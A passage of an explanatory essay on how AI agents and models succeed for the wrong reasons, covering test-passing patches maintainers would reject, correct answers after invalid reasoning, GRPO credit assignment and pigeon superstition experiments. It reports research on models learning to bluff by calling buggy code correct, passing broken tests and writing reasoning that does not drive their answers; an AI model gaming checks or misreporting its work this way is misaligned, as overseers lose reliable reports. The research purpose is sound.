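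Another approach is to ask the software's maintainers. For METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by AI agents without knowing who had written them. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. Some patches were rejected because they didn't work or broke something else, but others were rejected for poor style, so not every rejected patch was a false pass. The maintainers also accepted only 68% of the original human patches, all of which the projects had adopted. After METR corrected for this, the agents' rate of acceptable patches was still about 24 percentage points below their pass rate. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may be different now.

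FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI company Cognition, grades a code change on whether the project's maintainer would merge it, meaning adopt it into the project. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers built the tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* says the grade comes from hidden tests and a maintainer's list of criteria, covering whether the change works, whether it breaks anything else, and whether it follows the project's style and conventions. Version 2.0, which Cognition released in October 2026, uses the same standard. In Anthropic's comparison that November, its own Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 49.1%.

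A check like this would deal with two of the three bad date repairs. A maintainer who cared about the count would not accept a test that searches for the digit 1, and one who read the patch might notice that dividing seconds by 86,400 goes wrong when the clocks change. The third repair, which succeeded by accident, is harder to catch. The agent rewrote a working function and left the faulty leap-year function in the file, and a maintainer might object to both. But if the agent had then noticed that nothing used the faulty one any more and deleted it, the patch would be short, correct and tidy, and a maintainer would have every reason to merge it.

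FrontierCode's graders check more features of the result than a test suite does, including some that reflect how the agent produced it, but they still check only the result. In the formula, a stricter check lowers f, and it also lowers s because fewer episodes reach the more demanding goal. Good patches produced by accident still pass. That matters to someone who wants to predict how the agent will do on the next bug, though not to someone who only wants this one fixed.

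Stricter checks can also reject correct solutions. Wu and colleagues describe a study of 177 patches that reviewers had judged correct, in which 45 differed from the developers' own fix and some changed a different part of the program. Comparing patches too closely with the reference would fail these. Gupta and Joshi report a similar problem with a set of short programming exercises. The original tests had accepted about 15% of the solutions that a set of extended tests rejected, and on inspection only about half of those were wrong.

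### Right answers after invalid steps

In mathematics, the answer is often a number that a program can compare with the right one, so wrong answers rarely pass. But a model can write an invalid argument and still finish with the right number. If the argument led it to that number, this is a very clear case of deviant success, because the pass doesn't depend on a faulty test or an unusual machine.

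Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied how solutions with errors can still reach correct answers. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, with rewards for correct final answers only. Their annotators then read its solutions and sorted the errors in those with correct answers into six types.

| Type of error | Example | Cases |
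| --- | --- | --- |
| Neglected preconditions | The model divides by x without checking that x is not zero, and x happens to be 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | It cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | It tests n = 1, 2 and 3 and declares the rule true for every n | 21 |
| Miracle steps | After some confused working, it writes x = 1003 with no derivation | 21 |
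| Unverified assumptions | It assumes that a triangle is equilateral, and the largest possible triangle, which the question is about, turns out to be | 18 |
| Errors that don't affect the answer | It finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

These are not all equally accidental. Cancelling the 6s is clearly an accident, since the same move wrongly turns 12/24 into 1/4. Testing small cases and trusting the pattern is not a proof, but some of the problems came from the AIME, an American competition in which contestants submit only a whole number, and a sensible contestant who is short of time might do the same. Whether it counts as an invalid route depends on whether the task was to find the answer or to prove it.

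Mang and colleagues then tested stronger models on 32 questions, chosen because their small model had answered each correctly at least once in 32 attempts but never by valid reasoning. GPT-5 gave 29 correct answers, 4 of them with invalid reasoning. The figures were 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude Sonnet 4, and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. Strong models from 2025 therefore also reached correct answers by invalid reasoning, at rates from 14% to 48%. Because the questions were selected to invite the problem, we can infer very little from these rates about how often it happened on ordinary questions.

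*ContextRL* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger and more recent count, for models that answer questions about pictures. Among roughly 230,000 responses that an 8-billion-parameter model produced during training, Lu and colleagues identified about 20,600, or 8.9%, with a right answer and faulty reasoning. That is around 15% of the right answers, assuming the other responses they rejected had wrong answers. Two language models had to agree on each case, and people who inspected a sample of 1,000 confirmed errors in 95.8%. The figure does not carry over to the leading systems, because the model is small and the researchers had removed the questions it found easy.

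In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that spending more computation did little to reduce right answers with faulty reasoning. They had open models attempt each problem many times, and used several methods to choose among the attempts or to search step by step. People then checked the solutions for leaps in the argument, logical errors, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts, and could disregard small slips that did not affect the answer. Right answers with faulty reasoning turned up across all the models, benchmarks and methods.

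Accidental successes inflated pass@N the most, for the same reason that applied to the blind guesser. Suppose a model can't validly solve a problem but reaches the right answer by accident in 2% of its attempts. In 64 attempts it has a 73% chance of at least one right answer, so pass@64 will probably count the problem as solved. Mang and colleagues compared the usual pass@N with a version that also requires valid reasoning, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro. With 1,024 attempts at each 2024 AIME problem, their small model solved only 26.7% of the problems by the stricter measure, and they reported a gap of 31.2 points between the two measures.

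Lu and colleagues give the example of a picture showing two pairs of magnets, with the same distance between the magnets in each pair. The task is to say which pair has the stronger force. The model wrote that the magnets in both pairs attract each other, but the first pair has two south poles facing each other, so those magnets repel. It then wrote that the second pair includes a larger magnet, so the force there is stronger, which is the right answer.

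Lu and colleagues seem too harsh in counting this as a success by luck. The question was about the strength of the force, which is the same whether the magnets attract or repel. The model made a false statement but didn't use it. By Christoph Lumer's test, which Keil favours for human action, the success wasn't luck, because the model could have reached the same conclusion in the same way if someone had warned it about the poles.

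Another of their examples is a real accident. The model had to count the horses in a photograph, and the right answer was four. It overlooked a pale pony on the far left and reported a horse behind the fence on the right that did not exist. The answer was right because the two mistakes cancelled out. Correcting only the first would give five, and correcting only the second would give three. The 8.9% figure counts both the magnets and the horses as faulty solutions, so it overstates the number of deviant successes.

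### Whether the written reasoning is the route

All of this assumes that the model reached its answer through the steps it wrote, which may not be true. A language model writes its text one piece at a time, with everything it has already written as input, so the steps can influence the answer. But the model doesn't have to rely on them, and it might produce the same answer from something else it learned in training. In that case, an error in the written steps does not show that the model reached its answer by a deviant route.

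Mang and colleagues found some evidence of this. They made their model answer immediately, without any reasoning, and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The correct answer was included for 83% of the problems where the model's written solution had contained a miracle step, against 63% of those with other types of error. Mang and colleagues suggest that the model had probably memorised some answers from its training data and jumped to them when its derivations failed.

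With 64 tries, though, a model may list the right answer without having memorised it. For an AIME problem whose answer is 809, the model's list also included 807, 808 and 810, which looks more like a rough estimate than a memory of the number. Mang and colleagues argue that easy problems and lucky guesses can't explain the whole pattern, but they acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation between miracle steps and memorisation.

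If the model remembered the answer, it produced 1003 because it had seen 1003 and would probably do so again, so the miracle step is not an accident. The success is then more like GPT-5.2's knowledge of the edit_only parameter, because it is repeatable and depends on this particular problem having been in the training data. Changing the numbers in the problem would test whether the model remembered the answer, but asking the same question again would not.

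The objection applies equally to solutions without errors. If a model can write a bad argument for an answer it got some other way, it can also write a good one, so a flawless argument doesn't prove that the model reached the answer by sound reasoning. An evaluator who reads the steps is therefore measuring whether the written argument supports the answer. That is worth measuring for its own sake, for example when a student or an engineer will rely on the argument. To find out whether the model relied on it, an evaluator would have to change a step and see whether the answer changes too.

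An agent's actions are better evidence of how it succeeded than the written steps of a maths solution, which may have had no effect on the answer. In the date example, the agent's edit to the function that reads dates made the tests pass, whatever the agent had written about it. The transcript could still mislead us about why the agent made the edit, but not about which edit it made.

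## How outcome reward spreads credit over an episode

Giving a lucky episode a grade of 1 makes the pass rate slightly too high, and training on that grade also changes the agent. Reinforcement learning, or training on rewards, requires deciding how much credit each action gets, which is called the credit assignment problem. The most common rule for language models gives every action in an episode the same credit.

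### From a reward to a changed policy

The simplest method is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The agent attempts the task with its current policy, written π. At step t it is in a situation sₜ and takes an action aₜ, to which the policy had given the probability π(aₜ | sₜ). Afterwards the training program adjusts the policy's parameters, the numbers inside the neural network, in proportion to this sum over all the steps:

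sum over t of (Gₜ − b) × ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The return, Gₜ, is the total reward that arrives after the action, and the baseline, b, is usually the agent's average return. The last part, the gradient of the logarithm of the action's probability, is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely in that situation. The difference Gₜ − b is the action's credit. The update makes the action more likely if the credit is positive and less likely if it is negative.

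Subtracting a baseline makes the updates less noisy and does not change them on average. Suppose every action got the same credit c. Each would get a push upwards when the agent took it, but the probabilities have to add up to 1, so raising one lowers the others. Averaged over the actions a, the pushes cancel:

sum over a of π(a | s) × c × ∇ log π(a | s) = c × ∇(sum over a of π(a | s)) = c × ∇1 = 0

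An outcome reward arrives only at the end of the episode, so every step has the same return, 1 if the episode passes and 0 if it fails.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) means training a language model on rewards from an automatic check of its answer or code. Here an action is the writing of one token, a word or piece of a word. A widely used algorithm for RLVR is group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), with which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1. The model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt's credit depends on how it did compared with the others:

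credit of an attempt = (its reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives GRPO from REINFORCE and proves that, when the only reward comes at the end, every token in an attempt gets identical credit. GRPO compares attempts with each other but not the tokens within an attempt. If all the attempts pass or all fail, every token's credit is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

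### Eight attempts at one repair

Suppose the agent tries to repair the date program eight times and two attempts pass. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. The credits are:

each pass: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73

each failure: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

Suppose also that one pass was the sound repair and the other was the accident, in which the agent wrongly decided that the program misreads the year 2100. Every token in both attempts gets +1.73. The update makes the agent more likely to run the program before editing it, which was sensible, but also more likely to mistakenly blame the function that reads dates. One of the six failures may have found the faulty leap-year function and then made an error while writing the correction. Every token in that attempt gets −0.58, including those of the correct diagnosis.

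GRPO gives each success more credit when successes are rare. If four of eight attempts pass, each pass gets +1. If only one passes, it gets about +2.65. The larger credit makes sense when the lone success is a discovery, but a pass is most likely to be luck on problems the model can hardly ever solve, so lucky guesses on those problems get unusually large credit.

Equal credit does not change every token's probability equally. If the model already gave a token a 99% probability, the update can hardly raise it. The tokens that change most are those where the model could easily have written something else, and mistakes are often among them. The usual GRPO formula, which *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) sets out, averages over the tokens in an attempt, so a token in a long attempt counts for less than one in a short attempt. It also limits how far one update can move a token's probability.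 Neither adjustment depends on whether the token contributed to the result, so the paper proposes different weights for different tokens.

Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, criticised this way of assigning credit in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He imagined a model that attempts a maths problem a hundred times and gets it right three times. In those three attempts, he said, "every single token gets upweighted", including the wrong alleys the model went down before it found the solution. The only feedback is whether the final answer was right, and training applies it to a minute's worth of work, which Karpathy called "sucking supervision through a straw". He thought a person would instead review the solution and decide which parts had gone well. He also said that the earlier approach, imitating people,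 was much worse.

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) had made the same point about reinforcement learning in general. Methods like REINFORCE, it says, credit an action with whatever rewards follow it, "post hoc ergo propter hoc" (after this, therefore because of this). In the paper's example, Alice joins a football game with children she has never met. She plays badly, but her team wins because her teammate Megan is very good. If a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, REINFORCE makes everything Alice did more likely. The baseline doesn't correct this, because Alice didn't know how good Megan was and could only expect to win half the time, so the win counts as better than expected.

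### Why luck should average out

Karpathy described the problem as noise, which can average out over many episodes. The case for outcome rewards relies on this averaging and has three premises.

The REINFORCE update points in the direction that raises the average reward, when averaged over all the episodes the policy could produce. This is a theorem, and Mesnard and colleagues accept it.

Luck cancels out on average when it does not depend on the action. If Megan is equally likely to turn up whether Alice passes the ball or keeps it, luck adds the same average amount to the credit for both actions. That shared amount cancels for the same reason a baseline does.

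The argument also depends on having enough episodes for the actual updates to come close to their average. If all three premises hold, credit for luck disappears over training, leaving only credit for the difference each action made.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) gives an example in which an agent's first action takes it to one of two branches. On the skill branch, the reward is 1 if the last action is A and 0 if it is B. On the luck branch, a fair coin determines whether the reward is 1 or 0, whatever the agent does. The agent at first chooses every action at random, so it wins half the time and the baseline is 0.5. Every action in a winning episode gets a credit of +0.5, and every action in a losing episode gets −0.5.

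If the agent chose A as its last action, the push towards A is half the credit, because the agent chooses A half the time. If it chose B, the sign reverses, because making B more likely makes A less likely.

| Branch | Last action | Share of the branch's episodes | Result | Credit | Push towards A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skill | A | 1/2 | Win | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| Skill | B | 1/2 | Loss | −0.5 | +0.25 |
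| Luck | A | 1/4 | Win | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| Luck | A | 1/4 | Loss | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Luck | B | 1/4 | Win | +0.5 | −0.25 |
| Luck | B | 1/4 | Loss | −0.5 | +0.25 |

On the skill branch, every episode pushes the agent towards A. On the luck branch, the last action has no effect, yet each episode still changes how likely the agent is to take it. These changes add up to zero across the four cases.

The first action takes longer to learn. At the beginning, both branches give an average reward of 0.5, so the average update to the choice between them is also zero. Once the agent has learned to choose A on the skill branch, say 80% of the time, that branch's average reward is 0.8 and the agent starts to prefer it.

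Li and colleagues still object to the credits in individual episodes. A win on the luck branch gives the first action as much credit as a win on the skill branch does, and it also credits a last action that had no effect. Methods that discount rewards by delay give the most credit to the most recent actions. Li and colleagues compare this to attributing a good grade to turning over the returned test instead of to studying. They propose counterfactual credits, which depend on what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

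### Too few episodes

Li and colleagues also trained agents on a 100-step version of this task in which only the first and last steps could matter. Without added noise, several existing methods matched or beat theirs. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward, REINFORCE and PPO, a popular successor to it, both failed to learn the task within 3,000 episodes.

Over 100 steps, the noise in an episode's total reward has a standard deviation of about 30, while the better branch is worth only about 0.5 more than the other. An agent would need to average about 3,600 episodes just to reduce the noise to the size of that difference. The updates were right on average throughout, but the agents did not get enough episodes to benefit.

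Rewards in RLVR are usually less random than this, but it uses small groups of attempts. Suppose four of the eight attempts at the date program include a pointless step, such as listing the project's files twice, that doesn't affect which two attempts pass. Both passing attempts will include the step in 3 of 14 such groups, and neither will in another 3 of 14. So in 43% of these groups, the update makes a useless step more or less likely. These changes cancel only if the model meets enough similar situations before training ends.

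Long answers make the problem worse. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) splits a token's credit into the part due to that token and the part due to all the others, which can vary far more. Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, explains that the noise (variance) in an update depends on how each token's gradient varies and how each pair of gradients varies together. An answer of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs, so in the worst case the noise grows with the square of the length. According to Jang, AI companies score whole answers anyway because individual tokens are hard to score. For instance, whether code passes its tests depends on the whole program.

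There is some evidence that accepting the noise works better than computing finer credit. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with a version that gives each part of a solution its own credit, based on how often the model reached the right answer when it continued from several points in the solution. After the same number of updates, the model with finer credit was 1.5 points more accurate, but the continuations made up 91% of the text it generated. When both versions could generate the same amount of text, plain GRPO made 584 updates to the other's 50 and was 14.3 points more accurate. With equal training time, it was 7.8 points more accurate.

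Many crude updates therefore did better than a few careful ones, as the averaging argument would predict. But the models were small and wrote short solutions to maths problems, so credit was spread over fewer tokens than it would be in an agent's work over hours. Singh and colleagues also measured accuracy by the final answer, so a right answer reached by invalid reasoning counted as a success for either method.

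### Luck that repeats

The argument fails in a different way when the lucky result depends on what the agent does. The broken test in the date example passes every time the agent prints the dates next to the count. Attempts that print the dates therefore get more reward on average than attempts that don't, so the average update makes printing them more likely. The update follows the reward correctly, but the reward doesn't correctly measure success at the task. More episodes only make the agent learn to print the dates more reliably. The same is true of the agent that counts seconds on a test machine without summer time. As long as training happens on that machine, its method gets exactly as much reward as the sound repair.

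*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) works out when GRPO will teach a model to prefer such a pass. In one of its tasks, the model sees a Python function and has to decide whether it is correct. If the model answers "correct", it gets a reward b whether or not the function is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must also give an input, and it gets a reward r only if the function fails on that input. On a buggy function, "correct" is always a false pass. If the model's bug reports succeed with probability p, their average reward is p × r, and GRPO favours the false pass when b is larger than that.

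One of Bottman and Oblomkov's models gave a working input 73.5% of the time before this training. If calling a buggy function correct earned the same reward of 1 as a working input, the model would do better to call every buggy function correct. In seven set-ups, which also included logic puzzles and school maths problems with an "I don't know" option, they found no run that ended in near-total bluffing if honest attempts had earned more reward than bluffing at the start.

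When honest attempts earned slightly less reward than bluffing, the result depended on whether the model could improve in time. In one set of logic puzzles, honest attempts initially earned 95% as much as bluffing. Four runs drifted towards bluffing, then recovered as the model's honest attempts got better, and ended 68% to 85% honest. Bottman and Oblomkov also ran a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, at the initial average rate. Better work earned nothing extra in the lottery, and all four runs collapsed into bluffing.

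Rewarding a false pass does not always make the model more likely to repeat it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compares training on a set of tests with gaps to training on a stricter set. Of the attempts rewarded by the weaker tests, 8.82% failed the stricter ones. An audit of 2,821 of these attempts confirmed wrong code in about 48% (uncertainty range 36% to 61%). The rest included correct code that the stricter tests rejected. The paper attributes the extra reward to selection rather than learning, which suggests that the weaker tests rewarded errors the model already made without teaching it to make more of them.

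### Learning only from successes

Some training methods collect many episodes, discard the failures, and train the model to imitate the successes. In the skill-and-luck example, unlucky losses cancelled out lucky wins, so a method that discards the losses seems to have nothing to cancel the luck.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, showed this going wrong in a related method, in which the model learns to predict the action that came before a given return. To use the model, someone specifies a high return, and the model produces the actions that went with it in the data. Their example has three actions, which appear equally often in the data. One always pays 1. Another is a gamble that pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5, and the third is a gamble that never pays exactly 1. When someone asks the model for a return of 1, it imitates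 the episodes that got 1, of which two thirds took the sure payment and one third gambled and won. Its average return is then:

(2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × −2.5) ≈ −0.17

More data would not help, because the agent never imitates the episodes in which the gamble lost. To fix this, Paster and colleagues grouped episodes by what the agent did and labeled each with its group's average return, so that a lucky win gets the average return for gambling. In the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, this raised the score from 0.57 to 0.81 out of 1.

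Later work made the problem narrower. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that exact imitation of successes cannot lower the success rate when each episode simply succeeds or fails. The reason is that imitation multiplies the probability of each action by a ratio:

new probability = old probability × (success rate after this action / overall success rate in this situation)

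On the luck branch, both last actions succeed half the time, so the ratio is 1 and neither becomes more likely. Failures still affect what the agent learns, because an action that often fails appears less often among the successes. Russo finds that the method is too cautious. If one option succeeds 49.5% of the time and another 50.5%, an agent that starts by choosing at random will choose the better one only 50.5% of the time after imitation, which achieves 1% of the possible gain in success rate.

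This is consistent with the gambling example. If success means "got exactly 1", imitation raised the success rate from 1/2 to 5/6. But that definition leaves out how much the gamble loses when it fails. Russo therefore says the danger comes from treating any return above a threshold as a success. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the result as a preference for actions that sometimes give very high returns over actions that give high returns on average.

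Russo's guarantee applies to exact imitation, which would take unlimited data, and it covers the success rate, not how the successes come about. Suppose a model reasons validly in 30% of its attempts at a problem and gets the right answer in 90% of those, while its invalid attempts get it 20% of the time. It passes 41% of the time (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2), and 66% of the passes have valid reasoning. Exact imitation of the passes would therefore raise the share of valid reasoning from 30% to 66%, but about a third of the training examples would have invalid reasoning.

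### Does outcome reward improve the reasoning?

A similar calculation underlies the main argument that RLVR teaches models to reason correctly. Earlier research found that models trained with RLVR do better than their base models on a single attempt but worse on pass@N when N is large. This suggested that RLVR only makes a model more likely to use reasoning it was already capable of. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, replied that the comparison was unfair because pass@N credits lucky answers, which base models often produce.

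They prove that GRPO favours valid reasoning on average, assuming that valid reasoning leads to the right answer more often than invalid reasoning does and that the group of attempts is large enough for its average to be stable. In the example above, the mean reward is 0.41 and the standard deviation is about 0.49. Every attempt that passes gets about +1.20 credit, whether or not its reasoning was valid, and every attempt that fails gets about −0.83. But nine in ten valid attempts pass and only one in five invalid ones does, so the average credit is about +1.00 for valid reasoning and −0.43 for invalid.

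To test this, Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, with an RLVR-trained version of it on the stricter pass@N, which also requires valid reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning in each solution several times, and the researchers inspected some of the hardest cases themselves. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, the trained model scored higher at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The difference was less clear on two easier problem sets, and there was no improvement on a set with many physics questions.

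They also repeated the training themselves. The share of correct answers with correct reasoning rose slowly from the first steps. On easy problems, the model soon got nearly every answer right, but a substantial fraction of its solutions still had flawed reasoning. Their evidence comes from mathematics and a small number of models, and it relies on a judge that sometimes gave inconsistent verdicts.

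The theorem compares valid and invalid reasoning as two groups, so training can still reinforce particular bad habits. In the example, any method that succeeds more than 41% of the time gets positive credit on average. Dividing by x without checking whether it is zero is invalid, but x is usually not zero, so the habit might nearly always succeed. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail when a model's biases happen to give the right answer. Adly and colleagues thought their medical model was vulnerable to this because all of its GRPO training used multiple-choice questions.

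*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports problems where this seems to happen. Models solved them through flawed reasoning, and the quality of the reasoning, as judged by GPT-5-mini, did not improve during training. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that RLVR improved a model's arithmetic by changing its final output, without changing how it represented reasoning errors internally.

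The theorem also assumes that the answer depends on the written reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this in small models by cutting the reasoning short at different points and measuring how much the probability of the model's final answer changed. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle. RLVR improved accuracy, but on 19 of the 40 the answer depended less on the reasoning after training. On 18, it hardly depended on the reasoning by the end of training. Where the reasoning had become both unimportant and too vague for another model to follow, training the model to answer directly worked about as well.

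On those puzzles, the written steps are like the last action on the luck branch. They get credit whenever the answer is right, but they have little effect on the answer, so the reward does almost nothing to make them valid.

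## Superstitious behaviour in animals

Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied a simpler case in which rewards follow steps that make no difference. They give animals food at set times, whatever the animals do. Hungry pigeons soon repeat odd movements, as if the movements brought the food. Psychologists call behaviour superstitious when it arises or persists under rewards that do not depend on it. The term does not specify a cause, and psychologists still disagree about the cause.

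### Skinner's experiment

The American psychologist B. F. Skinner described the best-known experiment in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948). He kept pigeons at 75% of their well-fed weight and put each one in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper into reach at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, and held it there for five seconds.

Six of the eight birds developed movements so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when they counted them. One bird turned counter-clockwise two or three times between feedings. Another repeatedly thrust its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung the head and body like a pendulum, and one made brushing movements towards the floor without touching it. Skinner had not seen any of these movements to a noticeable degree before the regular feeding began.

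Skinner explained the pigeons' rituals by a feedback loop. If a bird happens to be turning its head when food appears, it becomes more likely to turn its head again. If the next food comes soon enough, it will probably arrive during another head turn, which strengthens the habit and makes further coincidences more likely. Some turns are not followed by food and some food comes without a turn, but overall the habit grows.

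The loop depends on short intervals between feedings. Skinner found 15 seconds very effective and one minute much less so. He reasoned that pigeons all do much the same things just after eating but vary their behaviour more as time passes, so after a long wait food is less likely to follow the same movement twice. He added that a long wait leaves time for more unrewarded repetitions, which weaken the habit. Once a habit was strong, he could lengthen the interval, in one case to two minutes, and the bird kept repeating it.

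Skinner followed one bird especially closely while it was getting food once a minute. Over many hours, a sharp turn of its head to the left grew into a hop from the right foot to the left. When he stopped the food, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before almost stopping. The hopping returned when he restarted the food. He stopped the food again until the hopping died out, but when he restarted it, the bird began to walk around the cage and never hopped again. This fits the feedback loop, since the movement that gets strengthened depends on what the bird happens to be doing when food arrives.

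Skinner argued that an animal can learn an action because a reward closely follows it, even if the action did not cause the reward. A machine or a person may arrange for the reward to follow, but he thought learning takes place "presumably because of the temporal relation only", meaning the order of the two events and how near together they are. He saw the same process in card players' rituals for changing their luck and in the bowler who twists an arm after letting go of the ball. Mesnard and colleagues objected to much the same rule in REINFORCE.

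Skinner's evidence for his explanation was thin. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, points out that Skinner did not report how many sessions he ran, how he identified the movements, or how close each one came to the food. Skinner's paper gives measurements only for the hopping bird. Writers still repeat his explanation as if it were settled. Kansala, Cicek and colleagues (2026), in *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism*, rely on it for a theory of why people feel free.

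### What the birds do just before food

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the experiment with much more detailed records. An observer pressed buttons to log each bird's behaviour from moment to moment, using 16 categories such as wing flapping and quarter turns. Four pigeons got food regardless of what they did, every 12 seconds in one phase and at irregular intervals averaging about 8 seconds in another.

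The birds' behaviour settled into two kinds. Interim activities, which included turning, flapping and pecking at the floor, came soon after a feeding, when more food was not yet due, and varied from bird to bird. The terminal response began later and continued until the food arrived. In all four birds, it eventually became pecking at the wall that held the food opening.

The birds did not peck at first. In the first few sessions, three of the four mostly kept their heads in the food opening, which was also the behaviour that most often coincided with the arrival of food. By Skinner's account, this behaviour should have become permanent, but the birds abruptly stopped it and began to peck the wall. One switched between its seventh and eighth sessions, although it had not pecked in any earlier session. No bird gave up pecking once it had started.

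Staddon and Simmelhag also made food depend on pecking a lit disc, called a key. This barely changed the pattern within each interval. The requirement seemed mainly to determine where the birds pecked, and to have little effect on whether they pecked or how often.

Staddon and Simmelhag compared the pigeons' early pecking to Pavlov's work on reflexes, in which an animal responds to a signal for food partly as it would to the food. Pigeons peck at food, so a pigeon that has learned when food is due may start pecking before it arrives. Staddon and Simmelhag thought this explained most of their cases, but it does not explain why the birds aimed at the wall. They also suspected that Skinner had sometimes recorded interim activities, which can be very striking early in training. They accepted that the hop he saw in one bird was a terminal response, because the bird hopped increasingly often as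 the next feeding approached.

### Birds that behave alike

*The Basis of Superstitious Behavior* (Timberlake and Lucas, 1985) reports nine experiments, each with four pigeons. Most of the birds got food every 15 seconds, 40 times a day, for about 20 days. The cage was much larger than usual so that the birds could move away from the food.

The birds behaved almost identically. After eating, they often circled away from the hopper, then came back and moved along the wall that held it, stepping from side to side, bobbing their heads, swinging their necks and bumping the wall with their breasts. This wall-directed behaviour appeared within the first two sessions. It included most of the movements Skinner had listed, but he had reported a different one for almost every bird, whereas each of these birds showed most of them. If chance coincidences had produced the movements, the birds should have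 differed, but they were alike from the start.

Four of the experiments tested whether rewards for particular actions could create or change this behaviour.

| What Timberlake and Lucas did | What Skinner's account predicts | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained two birds to peck the wall and two to turn in circles, then gave food regardless | The trained action keeps coinciding with food, so it continues | Pecking and turning faded quickly, and wall-directed behaviour took over |
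| Gave no food for 12 sessions, until the birds stood still, then resumed | New movements may appear, as with the hopping bird | All four birds soon went back to the same wall-directed behaviour |
| Gave food as soon as a bird had stayed by the hopper for three seconds | Wall-directed behaviour increases sharply | It fell slightly in three birds and rose slightly in one |
| Withheld food from new birds if they went near the hopper while waiting | Wall-directed behaviour does not take hold | All four birds developed it. One soon replaced it, two did it less over time and one kept it up |

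In the third experiment, birds that stayed by the hopper got food more often. Because they still walked away after each meal, they spent a larger share of their time walking. Timberlake and Lucas therefore ran a version with a constant rate of feeding and again found no consistent change.

Rewards had some effect. The birds that had learned to turn moved around more later, and two birds returned to the wall a little sooner when this brought food. Withholding food reduced wall-directed behaviour in most of the birds. Those birds then stood still near the wall or circled, as other pigeons in the study had done when nothing was required of them, rather than taking up arbitrary new movements.

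Timberlake and Lucas concluded that frequent food sets off feeding behaviour that pigeons already have. When they put the hopper in the middle of the floor, two of the four birds circled it with their heads down, as pigeons do when they search the ground for grain. Another mostly bobbed at a side wall, and the fourth did some of each. The link between moving along the wall and feeding is less clear. Timberlake and Lucas noted that young pigeons step, bump and bob their heads when they beg for food, but they left the question open.

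Later work with other birds supports the earlier findings from pigeons. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* (Ingvarsson and Fernandez, 2022) reviews experiments in which ring-necked doves, close relatives of pigeons, behaved much as pigeons do. Chickens on the same feeding schedule mostly scratched and pecked at the floor, which is how their wild relatives look for food.

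Skinner did not accept the criticism. In a passage from *Upon Further Reflection* quoted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, he says he is "quite sure of my original observation" and has often repeated it as a lecture demonstration. The two sides may have seen somewhat different things. Timberlake and Lucas suggest that Skinner watched his birds early in training, when they may vary more, and that a smaller cage would have made it harder to see that the movements were all aimed at one wall. Their own birds also differed, with some scratching more and others bobbing harder.

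A possible compromise is that food first sets off the movements and accidental pairings then keep them going. Timberlake and Lucas said they could not rule this out, but thought it unlikely because accidental pairings should make birds more different over time, and their impression was that the birds became more alike. An impression is weak evidence, but the failed attempts to strengthen the behaviour with real rewards also count against the compromise. If dependable rewards for staying by the wall hardly changed how much a bird did so, occasional coincidences are unlikely to have done more.

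### Closeness in time and contingency

A reward can come right after an action without depending on it. Psychologists use the word contingency for the dependence of reward on behaviour, and often measure it like this:

contingency = P(reward | action) − P(reward | no action)

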